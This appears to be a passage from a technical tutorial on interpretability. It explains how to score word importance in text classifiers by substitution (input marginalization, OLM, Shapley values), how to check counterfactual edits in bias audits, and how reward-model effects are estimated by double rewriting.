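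Pham and colleagues consider this remedy but object that a very predictable word leaves almost no probability for any other word. The experimenter would have to average over implausible substitutes and would again be feeding the classifier strange text. Two examples support their objection. In "a good stepping stone for director Sprecher", BERT's next choices after "stepping" are "rolling" and "casting". In a sentence about people who "prepare hot air balloons", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and its next choice is "compressed".

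But a low probability doesn't always mean a substitute is strange. In another review from the same paper, a director "spends too much time wallowing". BERT gives "much" a probability of 0.9987 and "little" only 0.0011. "Too little time" is ordinary English, and it reverses the complaint. Once "much" is removed, "little" has about 85% of the remaining probability, so the new score would mostly compare "much" with "little". That comparison is sensible, but the original score would give it almost no weight.

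Whether the remedy works therefore depends on why the word is predictable. If the word belongs to a fixed phrase, as "stepping" does, every single-word substitute breaks the phrase. If it is the usual choice among several words that make sense, leaving it out is reasonable. The probability alone doesn't distinguish these cases, so someone has to read the substitutes.

The experimenter can replace a fixed phrase as a whole. "Hot" is easy to guess mainly because "air balloons" follows it, and masking all three words removes those clues. In Kim and colleagues' method for two words, the experimenter chooses a substitute for one gap, uses BERT to predict words for the other gap given that choice, and multiplies the two probabilities. Chen and colleagues average the probabilities instead when they replace many keywords, because multiplication can let one likely combination dominate the result.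 Replacing the whole phrase gives one score for "hot air balloons" but doesn't show how much each word contributed.

Removing the original word from the candidates also leaves words with similar meanings. In the worked example, "good" makes up 60% of the remaining probability, so the score is only 0.24, compared with 0.80 when "terrible" is the only replacement. An experimenter can show these effects by reporting q and f(x) − m separately, along with the most likely substitutes.

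### Whether substitutes should fit the surrounding words

A basic choice is whether the replacement words should fit the rest of the text. Context-fitting replacement, which statisticians call conditional, draws them from words that occur with the rest of the text. Context-free replacement, which they call unconditional, draws them without regard to the rest of the text. The dispute over which is right began with tables of data but also applies to words.

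To see the difference in an extreme case, suppose a dataset contains only two texts, "scuba diving" and "bungee jumping", each half of the time. A classifier uses only the first word, returning 1 (water sport) for "scuba" and 0 for "bungee". The experimenter wants to know how important "scuba" is in "scuba diving".

Context-fitting replacement draws the substitute from the words that occur before "diving". Only "scuba" does, so the average output is still 1 and the score is 0. "Scuba" therefore appears to have no importance, although it is the one word that the classifier uses. This is the predictability formula with q equal to 1. Context-free replacement draws "scuba" half of the time and "bungee" the other half, so the average output and the score are both 0.5. But this method requires feeding the classifier "bungee diving", which never occurs in the data.

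Replacing several words at a time can reveal importance that single replacements miss. The usual way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing a team's earnings among its members. Here the words are the team. For any group of words S, let v(S) be the target model's average output when the words in S stay as they are and the experimenter replaces all the others. Now start with every word replaced and restore the original words one at a time. Each restored word changes the average output by some amount. A word's Shapley value is the average of that change over all the possible orders of restoring the words. For word i in a text of n words,

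Shapley value of i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that doesn't contain word i, |S| is the number of words in the group, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those words come before i. The Shapley values of all the words add up to the difference between the original output and the output with every word replaced.

In the example, the two methods disagree about only one group:

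| Original words kept | Average output, context-fitting | Average output, context-free |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "scuba" | 1 | 1 |
| "diving" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

With context-fitting replacement, restoring "scuba" first adds 0.5, but restoring it after "diving" adds nothing, because "diving" already determines the first word. The Shapley value of "scuba" is the average of the two, 0.25. "Diving" likewise gets 0.25, although the classifier doesn't use it. With context-free replacement, "scuba" adds 0.5 in either order and "diving" adds nothing, so their values are 0.5 and 0.

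Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a numerical version of this case to argue for context-free replacement. They think an input that a model ignores should get no credit, and their reasoning is causal. Someone who observes the word "diving" learns that "scuba" probably comes before it, but setting the second word to "diving" reveals nothing about the first, because the experimenter controls each input separately. On this view, an explanation of a program should describe how its inputs affect its output, regardless of how those inputs are related in the outside world.

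Janzing and colleagues also tested both methods on linear models, which multiply each input by a fixed number and add up the results. They defined an input's true contribution as its multiplier times its distance from its average value. Context-free replacement came closer to these contributions, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphones. But under that definition, an input with a multiplier of zero gets no credit, and whether it should is the point in dispute. The tests therefore show that context-free replacement recovers how a formula is written, but not that this is always what people want to know.

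In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for keeping the inputs realistic. They trained a neural network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the entry for sex changed. The new network made the same predictions as the old one for 98.5% of the data. Context-free Shapley values gave sex an importance of zero in the new network. Context-fitting values were similar for both networks, because the other entries contain information about a person's sex that the new network could still use.

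Janzing and colleagues could answer that zero is correct, since the new network no longer reacts to the entry itself. Frye and colleagues say that context-fitting values measure how much a model depends on the information in an input, rather than on the input's place in the formula. Someone checking for discrimination usually cares about the information, while a programmer looking for the input that triggers a fault needs to know what the formula uses.

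Their other main experiment concerns inputs that the edits make strange. They generated data in which 20 numbers normally agree with each other, except in outliers, where the first five disagree with the rest. A detector found every outlier. A correct explanation should give the first five numbers the highest scores. Context-free replacement failed to do so in a quarter of cases when the data had very little noise, and in two-thirds when it had the most, because it created new outliers by mixing numbers from different examples. Context-fitting replacement made far fewer errors. These experiments used tables and images of digits, so they don't measure how often the same thing happens with words.

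For text, Harbecke and Alt favor replacements that fit the context. They imagine a classifier that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Any edit that breaks the grammar of "It's a masterpiece" would then lower the positive score, so even "a" would look important. In their tests, the average correlation between context-fitting scores and deletion scores was 0.60 on judging whether one sentence follows from another, 0.52 on film reviews and 0.25 on judging whether sentences are grammatical. Choosing context-fitting replacement over deletion therefore changes the explanations considerably. Harbecke and Alt don't claim that this proves their explanations are better, since they know of no general test for explanations.

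Words in a sentence often repeat the same information, so replacing only one at a time with a word that fits the context can hide its importance. Suppose a program that screens job references rates people lower if the text contains "she". If the reference also says "Ms", a replacement model will almost always put "she" back, so the importance score for "she" is near zero. If the program ignores "Ms", that word scores zero too, and the program appears to ignore gender. Swapping "she" for "he" would reveal the program's response to the pronoun, although "he" would clash with "Ms". Changing both words together would reveal the response while keeping the text natural.

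The disagreement continues. In 2022, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* reported that there was no consensus, and that people could manipulate both kinds of explanation by changing how a model behaves on rare inputs. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023), written in part by two of Janzing's co-authors, objects that context-free values depend on how the model treats unrealistic inputs, and that context-fitting values depend too much on the data. It proposes a compromise that keeps the causal approach but runs the model only on realistic inputs. *cc-Shapley* (2026) claims that measuring importance requires causal context.

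### Matching the substitutes to the question

| Question | Substitutes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model respond to this word itself, whatever usually surrounds it? | Context-free draws from the vocabulary | Most edited inputs are nonsense |
| How does this word compare with others that do the same grammatical job? | Words of the same part of speech | Many don't make sense in the sentence |
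| How sensitive is the output to small changes? | Nearest neighbours in an embedding space | Opposites may count as neighbours |
| Does the wording matter when the meaning stays the same? | Synonyms that fit this sense of the word | People may take a low score to mean that the model ignores the word |
| What does one particular difference do? | A contrast chosen in advance | The result may not hold for other contrasts |
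| What does this word add to what the rest of the text reveals? | A masked language model's proposals, including the original word | Predictable words score near zero |
| What if the writer had used another word that fits? | The same proposals without the original word | Fixed phrases have no good substitutes |
| What does a change do that is easiest to describe in words? | A large language model's proposals, following an instruction | The proposals have no natural weights, and other words may change |

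## Checking what else the replacement changed

Replacing "great" with "terrible" in the worked example lowers the probability of a positive label by 0.80. That is true whatever else the swap does to the sentence. The stronger claim that the output depends on the reviewer's verdict requires a valid counterfactual, so the experimenter has to rule out every other change that could explain the drop.

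Sometimes it is enough to show that replacing a word changed the output. A program's legal advice is faulty if it changes with the client's name, whichever property of the name caused the change. But an auditor who reports that the program discriminates by race is also claiming that the race associated with the name caused the change.

### How a swap can mislead

The new word may itself affect the prediction. Suppose an experimenter measures how much "Smith" matters in "Smith directed this film" by replacing it with "Spielberg". The probability of a positive label may rise because the classifier associates Spielberg with praise. "Smith" then gets a large score, even if that name has no effect on the classifier's output.

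A swap can also break grammatical agreement. Changing "He hurt himself" to "She hurt himself" may change the model's output because of the mismatch rather than the gender. This happens more often in languages where more words have to agree. In Spanish, changing "Él es ingeniero" (he is an engineer) to "Ella es ingeniero" leaves a masculine noun after a feminine pronoun. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026), an audit of stereotypes in several languages, therefore swaps the subject and the occupation together, pairing "Él" with "ingeniero" and "Ella" with "ingeniera".

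Other swaps contradict the rest of the text, as when "She lives in Paris, France" becomes "She lives in Tokyo, France". Changing the country as well removes the contradiction, but the score then measures the effect of changing both words. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) gives the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", where swapping a single word can't turn the first sentence into the second. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) proposes changing several identity words together when auditing a classifier for fairness.

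A single word may also carry several properties. Changing "Emily applied for a loan" to "Lakisha applied for a loan" suggests a different ethnicity to most American readers, and perhaps a different age and social class. "Emily" is also the more common name. Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, had six models fill a blank with one of two first names and collected 300,000 responses. Gender affected the choices most, followed by age, then the name's popularity, then race. An experimenter who swaps names to study race could therefore be measuring the effect of age or popularity.

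Sometimes the swap changes the correct answer. Replacing "London" with "Paris" in "Should I drive on the left in London?" changes the answer from yes to no, so a large score for "London" shows that the model knows the rules of the road. To find bias, the experimenter needs questions whose answer should stay the same. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, chose questions about health, pay and law whose correct answers don't depend on the asker's race or gender. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses sentences that already contain everything needed to decide the label, so changing a name shouldn't change the label.

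Finally, the substitute may have a different number of tokens from the original word. Replacing "Rome" with "Ouagadougou" in "The film is set in Rome" probably turns one token into several, which shifts the position of every later token. Choosing substitutes with the same number of tokens avoids this but favours common names, since tokenizers tend to split rare ones. The result may then not hold for people or places with rare names.

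### Swaps that should change the answer

Bias audits that swap identity words often have to deal with swaps that change the correct answer. Garg and colleagues studied a toxicity classifier, a small neural network trained on Wikipedia comments to estimate whether a comment is rude or disrespectful enough to make someone leave a discussion. It gave "Some people are gay" a 0.98 probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 0.02. Neither sentence is an insult, so the difference is a fault in the classifier.

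"That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differ by one word, but people on internet forums use only the first as an insult. A classifier that gives the first a higher toxicity score is probably right. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals.

They measured the classifier's sensitivity with a list of identity words. For each comment x that contained one, they swapped in the others and calculated

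gap(x) = average of |f(x) − f(x′)| over all the swaps

The absolute value stops increases and decreases from cancelling out. On comments of at most ten tokens, the average gap was 0.140 for non-toxic comments and 0.241 for toxic ones. A toxic comment is more likely to contain an insult that works against only one group, so the higher figure doesn't show that the classifier was less fair on toxic comments. Garg and colleagues therefore concentrated on non-toxic comments. They acknowledge that this doesn't remove every asymmetric pair, since a harmless comment that mentions "black power" may become toxic when the swap turns it into "white power".

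They also trained a classifier with a penalty for giving different outputs to a comment and its swapped version. With the strongest penalty, the gap fell to 0.002 on non-toxic comments and 0.004 on toxic ones. Overall, the classifier still separated toxic from non-toxic comments about as well as before. But among the comments with identity words, it missed 83 toxic ones that the original classifier had caught. One of the researchers judged that 27 of these had asymmetric counterfactuals, meaning the identity word was part of what made them toxic. The new classifier caught 20 toxic comments that the original had missed, none of them asymmetric. Penalising every difference had made the classifier worse at recognising insults against particular groups.

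### Swapping patients' names

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, swapped names in descriptions of patients in acute pain. They started with six invented cases, such as a broken thigh bone and a migraine, and gave each patient a name like Greg Baker or Lakisha Washington. They used two names for each combination of four races and two sexes, and kept the rest of the text the same. Four models with 3 to 15 billion parameters rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and chose a type of painkiller. Young and Matthews compared each response with the response for a White man in the same case.

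After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no statistically significant differences. They then extended the audit to 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for a total of 24 configurations counting different reasoning settings separately. Most configurations also answered 50 cases from a clinician, and each set of cases had a second version that stated the patient's race and sex outright. None of the 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after correction across the whole study. The largest difference in pain ratings on the clinician's cases was 0.17 points.

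Six comparisons remained significant under a weaker correction applied within single configurations. In all six, the prompt stated the patient's race, and the model gave a Black patient a higher pain rating or offered opioids more often. The opioid results were less certain overall. In the first four models, the study could have missed a difference of about 20 percentage points between groups.

The audit also shows why one name per group is not enough. Gemma 3 12B gave Greg Baker an average pain rating of 7.67 and Todd Walsh 7.77, although both names stood for White men. The other seven groups' ratings were on average 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's, but only 0.010 higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who used only Greg Baker's name could have reported that the model rates White men's pain lower than everyone else's, when most of the difference came from one name.

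In a pilot, the descriptions included the patient's own rating, such as "Rates pain 9/10". Two of the four models copied that number every time, so changing the name could not affect their answers. A score of zero would have reflected this copying and would not have been evidence of fairness. Young and Matthews removed the ratings before the main tests. The same problem can affect any audit whose sentences make the right answer too obvious, because a model may treat people differently only when the evidence leaves room for judgement.

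A result about names may also not hold for other signs of the same identity. Tonneau and colleagues signalled race to three models, including GPT-5.2, through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or a direct statement. Names and earlier conversations usually produced little or no average difference between Black and White users, but dialect and direct statements often did produce a difference. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

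An auditor who has swapped only names should therefore claim only that the output does or doesn't depend on the names. Changing the dialect changes the grammar along with the signal about race. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, translated whole prompts into African American English, turning "I have had unexplained weight loss" into "I done had unexplained weight loss". A model might give different advice because it has seen less text in that dialect, rather than because of the signal about race. Users would receive worse advice in either case, but the remedies would be different.

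### Five checks and their blind spots

The easiest check is to measure the probability a language model assigns to the edited text and discard edits that look too unusual. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's threshold, the 99th percentile of unedited examples, can be used as the cutoff. It will probably catch sentences like "She hurt himself", but "Spielberg directed this film" passes easily because it is fluent, even though it can still be an invalid counterfactual. The threshold can also reject good edits, such as those with a rare surname, which makes a sentence less likely but not wrong. If the experimenter discards such sentences, the audit will cover only people with common names.

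Next, someone should read the edits and judge whether the intended property changed, whether the other relevant properties stayed the same, and whether the correct answer is still the same. It helps to ask these questions separately and to hide the target model's outputs, which could influence the answers. A language model can do this for thousands of edits, with people checking a sample. However, readers tend to notice only what they are asked about. A person judging whether a review is still about the same film may not notice that the edit made it more formal. A language model that judges its own edits may also miss the kinds of changes it tends to make.

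The third check is to use several substitutes and report how far their scores spread. Suppose replacing "great" with "terrible", "awful" and "wooden" gives it scores of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.35 (the last two are invented). Reporting only the average, 0.64, would leave out that "wooden" behaves differently, perhaps because the word rarely described acting in the classifier's training data. *Obscured but Not Erased* (2025), a study of nationality bias, replaced phrases such as "the Indian family" with names, drawing three times from ten names per nationality. It matched the names' gender to the original wording so that the swap would not also change gender.

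Using more substitutes doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. Ten names that suggest one ethnicity may all be rarer than ten that suggest another, and the average will still mix the effect of ethnicity with that of rarity. Tonneau and colleagues took names from three lists with little overlap and measured how each list shifted a model's answers. The average correlation between the lists' shifts was about 0.99. The correlation was about 0.84 between names and direct statements of race, and about 0.49 between dialect and the other signals. Agreement among many names therefore shows that a result holds for names, but it may not hold when a user reveals their race in other ways.

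A neutral swap replaces the word with another that shares the property under study, such as one White man's name with another's. It shows how much the output changes when that property stays the same. If changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" lowers the probability of a loan by 0.06, and changing "Emily" to "Allison" lowers it by 0.05 (both figures invented), the experimenter has little reason to attribute the first drop to ethnicity. For generated answers, the experimenter also has to allow for random variation between responses to the same prompt.

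The neutral swap should have the same side effects as the main swap. "Emily" and "Allison" are both fairly common names, so swapping one for the other doesn't show how the model reacts to a rare name. If "Lakisha" has three tokens and "Emily" has one, a better control would be to replace "Emily" with a rare three-token name associated with White women. Even this doesn't control for side effects the experimenter hasn't thought of.

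The last check is to swap in both directions. After changing "great" to "terrible" in some reviews, the experimenter has to change "terrible" to "great" in other reviews, where the writer chose "terrible". Reversing the first swap in the same review would only restore the original text and give the same number with the opposite sign. If "great" to "terrible" lowers the positive probability by 0.80, but "terrible" to "great" raises it by only 0.10, the rest of the text probably matters. Someone who wrote "terrible" is likely to have complained elsewhere in the review, so the edited version contradicts itself.

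A swap can be valid even when the results are unequal, because a classifier may respond more to criticism than to praise. Equal results can hide side effects that reverse along with the swap. If the model reacts to the rarity of "Lakisha" and not to the ethnicity it suggests, changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" and changing "Lakisha" to "Emily" will still have equal and opposite effects.

### Changing a concept instead of a word

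Sometimes one word expresses several properties, so replacing it changes them all. In the review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", replacing "Excellent" with "Terrible" changes the verdict on the decor as well as the food. An edit that changes only the verdict on the food has to add a word, as in "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The example comes from *CEBaB*, by Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), who paid people to make such edits to real restaurant reviews.

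The researchers began with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. Workers edited them to make a review's verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise positive, negative or absent, while keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then labelled each text's verdict on the four aspects, and five gave it an overall rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most of the labellers agreed that the chosen aspect had changed as intended.

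The researchers used these pairs to measure the effect of a whole concept. They subtracted the negative version's rating from the positive version's and averaged the differences over many reviews. They did the same with a BERT classifier's predicted ratings.

| Aspect changed from negative to positive | People's ratings (stars) | BERT's ratings (stars) |
|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 |
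| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 |

Like people, BERT gave food the most weight and noise the least, but it seems to have given service and ambiance more weight than people did. Deleting or replacing single words could not have shown this so directly, because reviewers describe good service in many different words.

Abraham and colleagues also used the pairs to test six explanation methods. Each method predicted how the classifier's output would change when an aspect changed, and the researchers compared the prediction with the actual change. Most of the methods did worse than a simple baseline, which looked for a different real review with the same verdicts as the edited review on all four aspects and used the classifier's output for that review. For example, if the edit changed the verdict on the food to terrible but left the decor excellent and the waiter rude, the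 baseline used another customer's review with those same opinions.

The baseline had an advantage because four of the six methods didn't receive the direction of the change. One of these four still matched the baseline at predicting the direction of the effect, though not its size. The result suggests that comparing carefully matched real texts is a reasonable alternative for experimenters who can't edit texts reliably. Real texts are natural, but two reviews with the same four opinions may still differ in length, style or other unlabelled features.

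The human edits may not be valid either. Workers often had to rewrite much of the review, and the labellers judged the aspects and the overall rating, but not whether the new text had become longer or more polite. Abraham and colleagues treat the classifier's response to these edits as the true effect of the concept, so the effects of any unintended changes are counted as part of it.

### Letting a language model write the edits

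Language models make this kind of editing much cheaper. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, paid about $60 for GPT-4o to rewrite 25,000 film reviews and then rewrite the results. They wanted to know how much properties such as length or sentiment affect the scores that reward models give other models' answers to guide their training, so they told GPT-4o to change one property and nothing else.

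GPT-4o also made unintended edits when it rewrote text. For instance, it nearly always corrected typos, whatever the instruction was. If the original has typos and the rewrite doesn't, the difference in reward includes the effect of the corrections. Reading the rewrites works well for confirming that the intended property changed, but Reber and colleagues found that it works less well for noticing unintended edits.

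Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, asking for the original property back, and to compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have been through GPT-4o, so both should have its side effects. In one test, the property was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should make no difference to a reward model. The researchers added typos only to reviews that did start with a vowel. One of these reviews received the following rewards:

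| Version | Opening words | Starts with a vowel | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "It wsa great to see smoe" | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | "Great to see some" | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | "It was great to see some" | Yes | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which makes starting with a vowel appear to have a large negative effect. Comparing the rewrite of the rewrite with the rewrite gives −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, as expected.

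The general argument takes a few lines of algebra. Let a be the effect of the property on the reward, t the effect of the original's typos and other features that rewriting alters, s the effect of the features that GPT-4o puts in their place, and b the reward for everything else. Then

original = b + a + t

rewrite = b + s

rewrite of the rewrite = b + a + s

Subtracting the rewrite's score from the original's gives a + t − s, which mixes the property's effect (a) with the side effects of rewriting (t − s). Subtracting the rewrite's score from that of the rewrite of the rewrite gives a, if s is the same in both rewrites. In practice, s varies from one rewrite to the next, so the side effects cancel only on average over many texts.

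The algebra depends on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects are equally likely in both directions. If GPT-4o made reviews longer when it made them negative, but not when it made them positive, the two rewrites would differ in length as well as sentiment, and the effect of length would not cancel out. The second is that the side effects and the property contribute separately to the reward. This fails if typos lower the reward more in a positive review than in a negative one. Reber and colleagues prove that the method gives the correct average under these assumptions, but they don't claim that the assumptions hold for every model.

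In the typo experiment, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as the researchers added typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also tested whether a sentiment classifier, DistilBERT, responded to the length of a review, which it should mostly ignore. They selected reviews so that the long ones were increasingly likely to be positive. Both methods estimated an effect near zero, but only the single-rewrite estimate drifted as the selection became more extreme.

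The researchers then compared double rewriting with the common practice of subtracting the average reward of, for example, short answers from that of long answers. For several leading reward models, the common practice gave much larger effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects of sentiment. Reward models' apparent preference for long answers may therefore come mainly from other differences between long and short answers. The true effects were unknown in this comparison, so the evidence that double rewriting is more accurate comes from the earlier tests.

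Double rewriting can give a correct comparison between two texts that no longer resemble the original. In one case, a chatbot had answered, "I'm sorry, I'm not sure I understand this", and asked what "task rabbit" meant. GPT-4o was supposed to make this answer more positive, but it wrote a cheerful explanation of the company TaskRabbit. The reward rose from 0.077 to 0.108. The second rewrite, which was supposed to be negative again, kept the explanation and received a reward of 0.094. The single-rewrite comparison gives an effect of 0.031 for positive sentiment, but much of that probably came from answering the question. The double-rewrite comparison gives 0.014, which is the effect of sentiment in an explanation of TaskRabbit. It applies to the original request for clarification only if the second assumption holds.

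The edit doesn't make sense for some texts. When the researchers asked for changes to the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, the final version was about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They dealt with such cases by reading samples and using only datasets in which the property being changed made sense.

The method also doesn't help with one-word swaps. Changing "great" to "terrible" and back restores the original sentence exactly, so the second rewrite has no side effects to cancel out those of the first. Experimenters who swap single words have to rely on neutral swaps and several substitutes instead.

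## Calculating the score for a classifier

After choosing and checking the substitutes, an experimenter still has to combine many outputs into one number. Kim and colleagues do this with input marginalization. In probability theory, marginalizing over an unknown quantity means averaging over its possible values, and here the unknown quantity is the word.

### Input marginalization

To score one word, the experimenter:

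1. runs the target model on the original text and records the probability of the label to be explained;
2. replaces the word with [MASK] and runs BERT, which returns a probability for every token in its vocabulary;
3. discards the tokens whose probability is below a cut-off;
4. puts each remaining token in the gap and runs the target model on the result;
5. averages these outputs, weighting each by its token's probability;
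6. converts the original output and the average to log-odds and subtracts the second from the first.

In symbols, let p(w) be BERT's probability for the substitute w, and let f(x with w) be the target model's output when w fills the gap. The average output is

A = Σ p(w) × f(x with w) / Σ p(w)

where both sums cover only the tokens above the cut-off. The score is

score = log₂[f(x) / (1 − f(x))] − log₂[A / (1 − A)]

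The fractions in brackets are odds. A probability of 0.90 corresponds to odds of 9, because the label is nine times as likely to apply as not.

In the worked example, the calculation is:

| Substitute | Probability | P(positive) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| great | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.450 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.255 |
| fine | 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.065 |
| terrible | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.0 | | 0.780 |

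The average output is 0.78, 0.12 below the original 0.90. The odds fall from 9 to about 3.55. The base-2 logarithms of these odds are 3.17 and 1.83, so the log-odds score is the difference, 1.34. Each unit of the score is a doubling of the odds, so the odds are about 2.5 times as high with the original word as with the average substitute.

Log-odds are useful when a classifier is nearly certain. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 and a fall from 0.50 to 0.49 are both differences of 0.01, but the first scores about 1 in log-odds and the second about 0.06. In a review that the classifier finds obviously positive, replacing any one word may barely change the probability, and log-odds make the words easier to rank. They can also make an unimportant change look large. If the computer rounds a probability to exactly 1, the odds are infinite and the score is meaningless. Reporting the two probabilities alongside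 the score lets readers judge whether the change matters.

Averaging over substitutes gives the second comma in "It's also, clearly, great fun" a low score. Replacing it with "not" cuts the classifier's output from 0.979 to 0.457, but BERT gives "not" a probability of only 0.002, compared with 0.978 for the comma and 0.009 for "a". Using only these three substitutes, the average output is 0.978 and the comma's log-odds score is 0.07. Replacing the comma with the padding symbol gives a score of 2.53.

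The division in step 5 is easy to overlook. The three substitutes have a total probability of 0.989, and skipping the division has the same effect as assigning the remaining 0.011 to words for which the classifier returns zero. The average then falls to 0.967, and the comma's score rises to about 0.7, roughly nine times its correct value. Kim and colleagues include the division in their formula but not in their printed algorithm, so anyone programming from the algorithm should add it.

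### How many candidates to keep

Kim and colleagues compared several ways of limiting the candidates with the full calculation, which uses all 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary:

| Candidates kept | Average number per word | Correlation with the full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Probability above 0.000001 | 3,186 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.00001 | 791 | 0.9999 |
| Probability above 0.0001 | 171 | 0.9988 |
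| Probability above 0.001 | 33 | 0.9928 |
| The 1,000 most likely | 1,000 | 0.9958 |
| The 100 most likely | 100 | 0.9823 |

They chose a cutoff of 0.00001, but 0.001 takes far less computation and still agrees closely with the full calculation. It also does better than keeping the 100 most likely words, with a third as many runs. The number of words that fit a gap varies a lot, so a fixed limit wastes runs on set phrases, where only one word fits, and leaves out plausible words where hundreds fit.

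A high correlation says nothing about whether the full calculation is itself faithful.

The candidates' probabilities also depend on the replacement model's training. When Kim and colleagues trained BERT further on film reviews, the score of "film" in "a deep and meaningful film" fell from 0.256 to 0.007, and the score of "movie" in "the performances take the movie to a higher level" fell from 0.631 to 0.321. They consider the new scores more reasonable, since neither word expresses an opinion. But a model trained on film reviews probably gives "film" and "movie" higher probabilities in these sentences, and predictable words get low scores however the classifier uses them. The classifier didn't change, so the drop in scores can't show that it relies little on these words.

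### Averaging before taking logarithms

Kim and colleagues average the probabilities, then convert the average to log-odds. Converting each probability to log-odds before averaging gives a different score. In the worked example, the log-odds for the four substitutes are 3.17, 2.50, 0.89 and −3.17. Their weighted average is 2.11, which gives "great" a score of 1.06 instead of 1.34.

The two orders give different quantities. Averaging probabilities gives the probability that someone should assign to the label if they knew BERT's probabilities and the classifier's outputs, but not which word was in the gap. Input marginalization is meant to estimate this probability. Averaging log-odds instead gives the typical size of the change in log-odds when one word replaces another.

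The second calculation is far more sensitive to extreme outputs. Suppose the classifier gave "The acting is terrible" a probability of 0.0001 instead of 0.10. Either value means that the review is very probably negative. The score of "great" would rise only from 1.34 to 1.43 if we averaged probabilities first, but it would nearly double, from 1.06 to 2.07, if we averaged log-odds, even though BERT proposes this substitute only a tenth of the time. Two programs that use the same substitutes and the same classifier can therefore give a word different scores because they average at different points.

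### Sampling the substitutes

Harbecke and Alt published OLM (occlusion and language modeling), a method closely related to input marginalization, in the same year. For each word, it draws 100 substitutes at random, with likelier words drawn more often, and averages the target model's output probabilities. The score is the original probability minus this average. With enough draws, the score for "great" in the worked example is 0.12.

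Random draws add error. The standard error of the average is the standard deviation of the outputs divided by the square root of the number of draws. In the worked example, the standard deviation is 0.24, so 100 draws give a standard error of about 0.024, which is acceptable for a score of 0.12. Ten draws give about 0.075. There is also a 35% chance that ten draws don't include "terrible", which would make the score far too low.

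*Explaining Natural Language Processing Classifiers with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke, 2021) gives a real example in which a RoBERTa classifier correctly labels the review "good film, but very glum" as positive, with a probability of 0.98. OLM gives "glum" a positive score, even though the word is a criticism, because many of the words BERT substituted for it made the positive label less likely. The most frequent substitute was "bad", which came up 26 times in 100 and lowered the probability to 0.003. Those 26 draws alone add 0.25 to the score.

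The average is harder to interpret when the replacement model favours one label. Harbecke tested classifiers that label sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In "The person confessed responsible", BERT replaced "confessed" with "was", which corrected the sentence and changed the classifier's label. Because BERT tends to produce grammatical sentences, replacing a word often corrects an ungrammatical sentence but usually leaves a grammatical one correct. In pairs of sentences built around verbs, the verb's average score was 0.400 in the ungrammatical versions and 0.096 in the grammatical ones, though the classifier may depend on the verb just as much in both. Harbecke therefore considers the scores on this task meaningful only under some conditions.

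### What the axioms establish

Harbecke and Alt justify OLM partly with axioms, which are properties that a scoring method ought to have:

| Axiom | Requirement | OLM |
|---|---|---|
| Class Zero-Sum | A word's scores for all the labels add up to zero | Satisfies it |
| Implementation Invariance | Two models that always give the same outputs get the same scores | Satisfies it |
| Linearity | If a model is a weighted sum of other models, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs | Satisfies it |
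| Sensitivity-1 | A word's score is the change in output when the word is occluded | Satisfies it |
| Completeness | The scores of all the words add up to the model's output | Fails it |

Harbecke and Alt propose Class Zero-Sum themselves, reasoning that a word can't be evidence for every label at once. In the worked example, "great" scores 0.12 for the positive label. The probability of the negative label is 0.10 with "great" and 0.22 on average after the replacement, so its score is −0.12, and the two scores add up to zero. This holds for any number of labels, because the probabilities add up to 1 both before and after the replacement.

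A method can't satisfy both Class Zero-Sum and Completeness. Under Class Zero-Sum, each word's scores add up to 0 across the labels, so the total over all words and labels is 0. Under Completeness, the scores for each label add up to that label's probability, so the same total is 1. OLM satisfies Class Zero-Sum, so its scores can't be read as shares of the output. If the words in a review score 0.12, 0.02 and 0.01, their sum of 0.15 doesn't have to match an output of 0.90.

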